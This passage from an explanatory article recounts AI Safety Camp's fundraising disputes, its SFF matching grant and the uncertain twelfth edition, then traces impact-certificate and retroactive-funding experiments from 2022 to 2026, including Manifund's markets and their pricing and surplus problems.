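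Ellen objected that Habryka was judging him without saying which arguments were wrong. Linsefors said Ellen had not accepted any project she would have rejected, and that the organisers had little involvement once a project started. Bushnaq agreed with Habryka that Ellen was wrong about the technical question, but wanted to keep the camp going. He thought his own edition had been excellent, and Ellen had held the same views then.

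A former participant who runs AI safety groups in Hungary suggested several other obstacles:

- **Breadth:** The camp hosted both technical research and campaigns to pause AI, and donors could not pay for one without the other. Ellen replied that separate fundraising could split the organisers into factions. They also spent at least half their time on general work for the whole camp, so dividing their pay by subject made little sense.
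- **Stipends:** These made up $230,000 of the $300,000 that the camp sought at most for its eleventh edition, and a similar programme managed without them. Ellen agreed that the camp could run without stipends too. For the tenth edition, the organisers had offered $1,000 each to 42 participants from low-income countries and turned down 81 other requests.
- **Weak projects:** The least promising projects could put off the most capable research leads. Linsefors answered that the camp was not trying to attract prominent researchers, who could find collaborators without it.

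She was reluctant to redesign the camp based on guesses about what funders wanted. It had survived every year since 2017 by running what the organisers thought was the best programme. Donors who worried about being linked to Ellen could give anonymously.

The former participant had also written that supporting the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy because of Ellen's public positions. The head of Open Philanthropy's team for building capacity on global catastrophic risks, who had evaluated the camp, denied this, saying that the leadership's involvement in protests against AI had not been a factor in the decision to decline. The official added that the team would be unlikely to give such involvement much weight in any decision about a talent programme, but did not say why it had declined. Ellen had suggested three reasons in early 2024, which the official did not address: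 the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programmes, he and Linsefors would not choose research topics to please its staff, and he had harshly criticised Open Philanthropy online for supporting companies that were trying to build AGI.

### The eleventh edition and Linsefors's departure

*Funding Case* (Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch, 2024) opened the next fundraiser on 23 December 2024. The tenth edition had drawn 405 applications, 65% more than the previous one. If the organisers raised $15,000, they would support ten projects but not run a full edition. If they raised $40,000, they could add $21,000 left over from earlier camps and pay Robert Kralisch, a researcher who had joined as an organiser, and Ellen $30,500 each to run 25 projects. A third organiser would take the cost to $70,000.

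Linsefors was leaving AI Safety Camp and would stay on only as an adviser. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, wondered whether the camp was in a vicious circle in which organisers left for lack of funding and funders stayed away for lack of organisers. Linsefors did not blame the funding. She told the camp's donors that she was mainly tired of organising and wanted to do other things. She said that she normally stopped feeling inspired by an event after running it a few times, that carrying on then drained her, and that this had nothing to do with any fault in the camp.

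Chen made a small donation "under the principle of retroactive funding". He thought that people who had done good work deserved some support from the community, but he didn't try to estimate the value of that work and admitted that he was relying mostly on what he had read online. He also gave three reasons not to donate more: he disliked the campaigns to pause AI, Linsefors was leaving, and he could not understand why other donors were holding back. He gave the money in thanks for past work, but it went towards the next edition, which he had doubts about.

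Another commenter, Jason, was just as puzzled by the other donors, so he made an offer that depended on their pledging about thirty times as much. Chris Leong, who had debated impact purchases with Linsefors in 2020, gave a small amount in recognition of what the camp had done for him. He had taken part in the camp that same year and later led a project on using AI to give wise advice. Because he had benefited himself, Leong could judge what he was paying for better than Chen could, but like Chen, he did not say how he chose the amount.

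### SFF's grant and the twelfth edition

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a larger offer to the camp, $200,000 for general support. Of this, $110,000 was a matching pledge, which the camp could collect only as other donors gave. Another $20,000 was a speculation grant that SFF had awarded before the main round ended.

SFF had divided its evaluators into three groups, and the whole $200,000 came from the three people in its "Freedom" track. At least two of them already thought highly of the camp's record: the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise the camp quoted in its fundraisers, and Nell Watson, who had written that the camp had supported her own projects over several editions. The third was anonymous. SFF published only the group's combined figure, so it is unclear which of the three favoured the grant.

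The eleventh edition of AI Safety Camp ran from January to April 2026. That January, Ellen's appeal *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* sought at least $20,000 for the next edition, with a goal of $90,000. Nobody had yet pledged anything, and $90,000 of SFF's match remained. If donors gave the full $90,000, the match would bring the total to $180,000. The organisers needed $126,000 for basic costs, and the rest would let them plan further ahead and look for an additional organiser. Another version of the appeal, from AI Safety Camp, listed the remaining match as $50,000, which suggests that donors had by then claimed $60,000 of the original pledge.

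The match expired on 31 March. One donor to AI Safety Camp, Erik Leklem, was leaving a career in the US government for AI safety and working on a camp project at the time. As of early December 2026, no final total for the fundraiser and no announcement of a twelfth edition has been found. By the same time a year earlier, applications to join the eleventh edition had already closed, on 23 November 2025.

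## Impact-certificate experiments since 2022

In 2020 Linsefors doubted that investors would put money into risky altruistic projects in the hope of selling the few great successes. From 2022, several groups sought such investors by building impact markets, in which investors pay for a project at the start and a retroactive funder may later buy the results. Manifund, the website that later hosted AI Safety Camp's fundraisers, lists Christiano, Grace, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the blogger Scott Alexander as the idea's champions. No credit to Linsefors has been found in the organisers' accounts, though Chris Leong, who had debated impact purchases with her, gave feedback on the announcement of the first contest.

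### How investors fit in

*Impact Markets*, an essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the mechanics in the most detail. A funder announces that it will buy good results. A founder divides the project's impact certificate into shares and offers enough of them to cover the costs. Investors pledge to buy shares, but nobody pays until the pledges cover the project's needs, because a partly funded project, such as half a medicine factory, may produce nothing. The founder then does the work. If it goes well, the funder decides what the result is worth and pays the shareholders in proportion to their holdings, including the founder if the founder kept some shares. If it goes badly, the funder pays nothing and the investors lose their money.

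Investors do the forecasting that would otherwise fall to a grantmaker. Alexander had run a grants programme and knew how hard it was to judge proposals in fields outside his own. With investors involved, someone who understands epidemiology can decide whether to invest in a malaria project.

Suppose an investor puts $10,000 into a project with a 20% chance of success. To break even on average, the investor needs to receive

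$10,000 ÷ 0.2 = $50,000

if the project succeeds. This assumes that the funder buys every success. If only half of them find a buyer, the price has to double to $100,000, for the same reason that Linsefors's workshop organisers needed more when buyers were scarce. If the founder kept 20% of the shares, the break-even price for the whole certificate rises from $50,000 to $62,500, because the founder collects a fifth of it.

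### Who keeps the surplus

Suppose a success is worth $200,000 to a funder. If the funder gives $10,000 each to five such projects, it spends $50,000 and gets one success on average, which leaves a surplus of $150,000. If it instead waits and pays the full $200,000 for a success, it gets no surplus.

A reader called Zach made this objection in 2024, in the discussion of a new market on Manifund. Zach imagined a project that costs $1 and will predictably be worth $10. A grantmaker would pay $1 for it. In the market, either the first investor to notice the project pays $1 and later collects $10, or the founder covers the cost, keeps all the shares and collects the $10.

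Alexander's rule for that market was meant to stop funders from paying more than they would through grants. Funders would work out what grant they would have made beforehand and adjust it for the chance of success. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate once the conference has gone well. In the example above, the funder would pay $50,000, the same as for five grants, and keep the surplus. But the investor would only break even, earning nothing for choosing projects or for the wait. A commenter who had discussed the design with Alexander had been more worried about the investors than the funders, because the investors seemed to be taking on extra risk without any reward.

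Both sides can gain if investors choose better than the funder. If 40% of an investor's choices succeed and only 20% of the funder's do, the investor breaks even at $25,000 per success, while the funder would have to spend $50,000 on grants to get one. Any price in between leaves both better off. Alexander made this argument with larger sums, and it helps only investors who know better than the funder which projects will succeed.

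It does not help with projects that everyone can see are good, where an investor profits just by being first. Alexander suggested that investors could compete to cover a project's costs in return for the smallest share, with the founder barred from selling the rest, but he wasn't happy with this. In 2024 he also gave direct grants to his favorite applicants before the market opened. Another commenter pointed out that this should have removed the most obvious bargains.

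Zach then found a case that the pricing rule could not handle. A project costs $10, and the funder sees a 1% chance that it will produce $100 worth of good. The expected value is $1, so the funder would not have made a grant. An investor who thinks the odds are much better pays for the project, and it succeeds. The funder has no hypothetical grant to adjust, and dividing the $10 cost by 1% gives a price of $1,000 for something worth $100. One reply was that the funder should pay $100, since it would pay nothing for the many similar projects that failed, but this returns to paying full value. Impact markets exist largely for projects like this one, in which an investor sees something that a grantmaker has missed, and there was no settled rule for what the investor would earn.

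### Harmful projects and the 2022 contest

Dawn Drescher, Matt Brooks and two colleagues proposed a general impact market in 2022. They thought it could make funders who bet on rare successes ten or even a hundred times as efficient, partly because these funders would no longer bear the cost of failures. This is hard to believe, because investors who pay for five projects to get one success have to charge for all five to break even. The funder saves money only if the investors choose projects better or the funder's own time is expensive.

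Drescher and colleagues also worried that the market would reward dangerous gambles, because an investor can lose no more than the original stake, however much harm a project does. Alexander gave the example of a $1 million malaria project with a 75% chance of doing $5 million worth of good and a 25% chance of causing side effects that do $100 million worth of harm. On average the project does about $21 million worth of harm, so a careful grantmaker would refuse it. But an investor who cares only about money can expect to receive $3.75 million, because the funder pays $5 million if the project succeeds.

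Drescher's group wanted funders to value a result at no more than the good a reasonable person would have expected from the project beforehand. A reckless project that happened to turn out well would be worth nothing. But funders would then have to judge plans again, which impact purchases were supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander thought spotting a possible disaster was at least easier than predicting whether a project would work. He also suggested that a market could refuse to list especially risky projects, though its staff would need good judgement to recognise them.

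The group's first test was a contest for EA Forum posts, with a budget of about $10,000. Forum posts seemed unlikely to do great harm, and both the forum's moderators and the contest's organisers could screen them. A commenter called Ofer complained that the announcement promised payment "for outcomes, not for promises" without properly explaining the limit on rewarding lucky gambles. Ofer recommended banning posts about AI and biological risks, because authors could not reliably predict which ones the judges would consider safe. Drescher replied that a longer explanation would have put people off, and restated the limit. The organisers invited AI safety research that did not make AI more capable, and later rewarded a post about how slowly good conversations about advanced AI were spreading among machine-learning researchers.

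For legal reasons, the contest had no investors, so it was in effect a small impact purchase. Drescher explained in *Summer 2022 EA Forum Contest* that the organisers based their valuations on the cost of commissioning a similar article. They offered to buy 20% of each post they liked, which roughly used up the budget, and most authors accepted. They turned down one post because they suspected it did slightly more harm than good.

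Only 3 of the 20 valid entries were new. The organisers had accepted posts from the month before, but expected about 40% of the entries to be new. Drescher concluded that impact markets needed investors, because founders would not sell shares cheaply at the start unless they needed the money. Such a sale is some evidence that a founder needs the money, but founders might also sell shares in projects they would have carried out anyway, to reduce their own risk.

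### The forecasting mini-grants of 2023

Alexander and Manifund ran a market with real investors in 2023. They limited it to forecasting projects, which Alexander felt qualified to judge. The limit also kept out most projects that could do serious harm. A lawyer had told Alexander that the certificates were unregistered securities, so only accredited investors, who must meet an income or wealth test, could take part.

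Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on the results, and investors funded 18 projects. About six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median became the offer for the whole certificate. According to Astral Codex Ten, investors had put in $33,220, but the medians totaled $21,125 and only one project made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifund then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

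Four of the top-rated projects turned out as follows:

| Project | Investors paid | Investors were due |
|---|---|---|
| Classes on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament (main investor only) | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio, a tool for choosing the size of a bet | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| A study of long-range forecasts | $3,000 | $2,000 |

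Investors as a group lost at least 19% even after the higher offers. The founders of OPTIC and Manifolio had kept shares worth $4,324, which left at most $26,801 for the investors.

The Maryland classes show the surplus problem in practice. Max Morawski, who taught them, expected about 10 students and got 60. He had sold the whole certificate for $300, so the entire $7,500 payment went to his investor. Alexander regretted this and invited Morawski to ask him for help with other expenses. The classes' full value was also unclear. Alexander roughly estimated it at $100,000, based on how many students might go on to donate or do useful work, but he distrusted this estimate, and most judges settled on $5,000 to $10,000.

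Investors and judges favoured different projects. Investors put $8,000 into subsidising prediction markets on the betting site Polymarket, but the judges saw little need for the subsidy. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news-style display of forecasts, because its founder valued it at $20,000. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. Alexander noted that an ordinary grant could have covered the founder's costs up to that amount.

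One project, Devansh Mehta's impact market for investigative journalism in India, was not finished in time. Four judges gave it low valuations, but the fifth recommended $50,000, more than twice what the others had assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median valuation was $1,000. Alexander felt that he had failed Mehta, because the judges had ended up predicting the project's future, as grantmakers do. He let Mehta and the main investor choose between taking the $1,000 and waiting for a later valuation, which could pay from nothing to $10,000.

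Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10. It had worked mechanically, but he called the market "in many ways fake" because it had one buyer, one selling date and a fixed budget. Manifund gave the trial 7 out of 10.

### The 2024 market and its missing sales

The next market was supposed to have several buyers. Manifund reported that Alexander and his judges first gave $1.35 million in direct grants to 33 projects. They then invited the other applicants to sell certificates, and more than 50 proposals were on offer when the market opened. Manifund named five possible buyers: Alexander's next grants round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), and EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund and Infrastructure Fund. They had "expressed interest" in paying for successes after a year, but had not committed any particular amount.

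Anyone could now invest, not only accredited investors, because the money stayed within charity. An investor who doubled $100 could give the $200 to any charitable project but could not withdraw it. This removed the personal profit that was supposed to attract skilled investors, and left the winners with only more say over where charitable money went.

This time the organisers allowed AI safety and community-building projects. Alexander's team had read every application, but one commenter thought the market still needed a separate quality check before listing projects. At least nine projects reached their minimum funding, according to a question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. These projects included the first year of the group AI Safety Tokyo and a plan to hand out copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*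 in Bangalore.

There is no known record of any of the five funders buying a 2024 certificate, though they may have bought some without announcing it. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications. One gave Elaine Perlman $94,000 to continue lobbying for kidney-donor tax credits, and the post notes that 29 members of Congress had backed the bill since her last grant. Alexander was rewarding a track record, but through an ordinary grant for future work.

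EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund on 11 August 2026, so the LTFF can no longer make purchases. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* sets aside no money for certificates. It assigns up to three-quarters of the remaining money to grants that the LTFF's managers would oversee, mainly through a new funding round called Lightcone Commons, and the rest to the new fund.

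Anyone still hoping to sell a certificate to the LTFF lost that buyer when the fund closed, and its successor never expressed an interest. The closure does not explain why no LTFF purchases were announced in 2025, when the results were due. The managers gave the successor a new name because they thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, the same people whose judgement investors had been betting on. Alexander had warned in his essay that a funder could change its leadership or priorities before investors could sell. He had named the FTX Future Fund as a possible large buyer, and it disappeared along with FTX.

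### Retroactive funding in cryptocurrency

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum, has also held rounds since 2021 that reward software and other public goods for the benefits they have already provided. No reliable current total for these rounds has been found. Mehta's journalism project used Hypercerts, which are impact certificates recorded on a blockchain. The Hypercerts Foundation was still raising money in late 2025, when Giveth, a cryptocurrency donation platform, listed it as due about $10,300 in matching funds, or about 23 donors at the reported $448 per donor. This money was to support the foundation and did not come from selling certificates.

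### Why the effort faded

Certificates were a small part of Manifund's work even in 2023, when it sent $45,000 to certificate projects and about $2 million to ordinary grants. Manifund found that it had to recruit founders, investors and retroactive funders at once. Retroactive funders were the hardest to persuade, because most donors think about what their money will make possible in the future. Investors who could judge projects well were also scarce, and they rarely helped the projects they backed.

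Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes in a 2023 essay contest about AI, and Manifund invited entrants to sell shares in any prize money they won. Only five essays got certificates, and none of them won. The essays were already finished, so investors' money could not have helped anyone write them.

The slow pace also drew Manifund towards other work. After investors funded the 2023 mini-grants, its staff had little to do on the market for six months while the founders worked on their projects. During that time, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at the FTX Future Fund, suggested giving chosen individuals budgets to make grants, and introduced the staff to a donor. Grantmaking of this kind became one of Manifund's main programmes.

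By 2026 Chen had concluded that small trials were not worth the complication. When he proposed a session on the future of impact markets at a conference that year, nobody signed up, although Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers. Chen still thought markets were the best way to coordinate large-scale charitable spending. None of the trials tested this, and they stayed small largely because big funders never committed to buying.

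Chen now thinks that many founders should set up companies. Charitable funds could buy shares at the start, and larger funders could later pay the company for good work or buy out the early investors. Company law already has rules for dividing ownership and profits, so founders would not need a new kind of certificate. But a company that produces AI safety research still needs somebody to pay for the results. For projects that remain charities, Manifund plans to start with demonstrations in pretend money. It plans to publish estimates of what the projects have achieved, and hopes that donors will come to trust those estimates.
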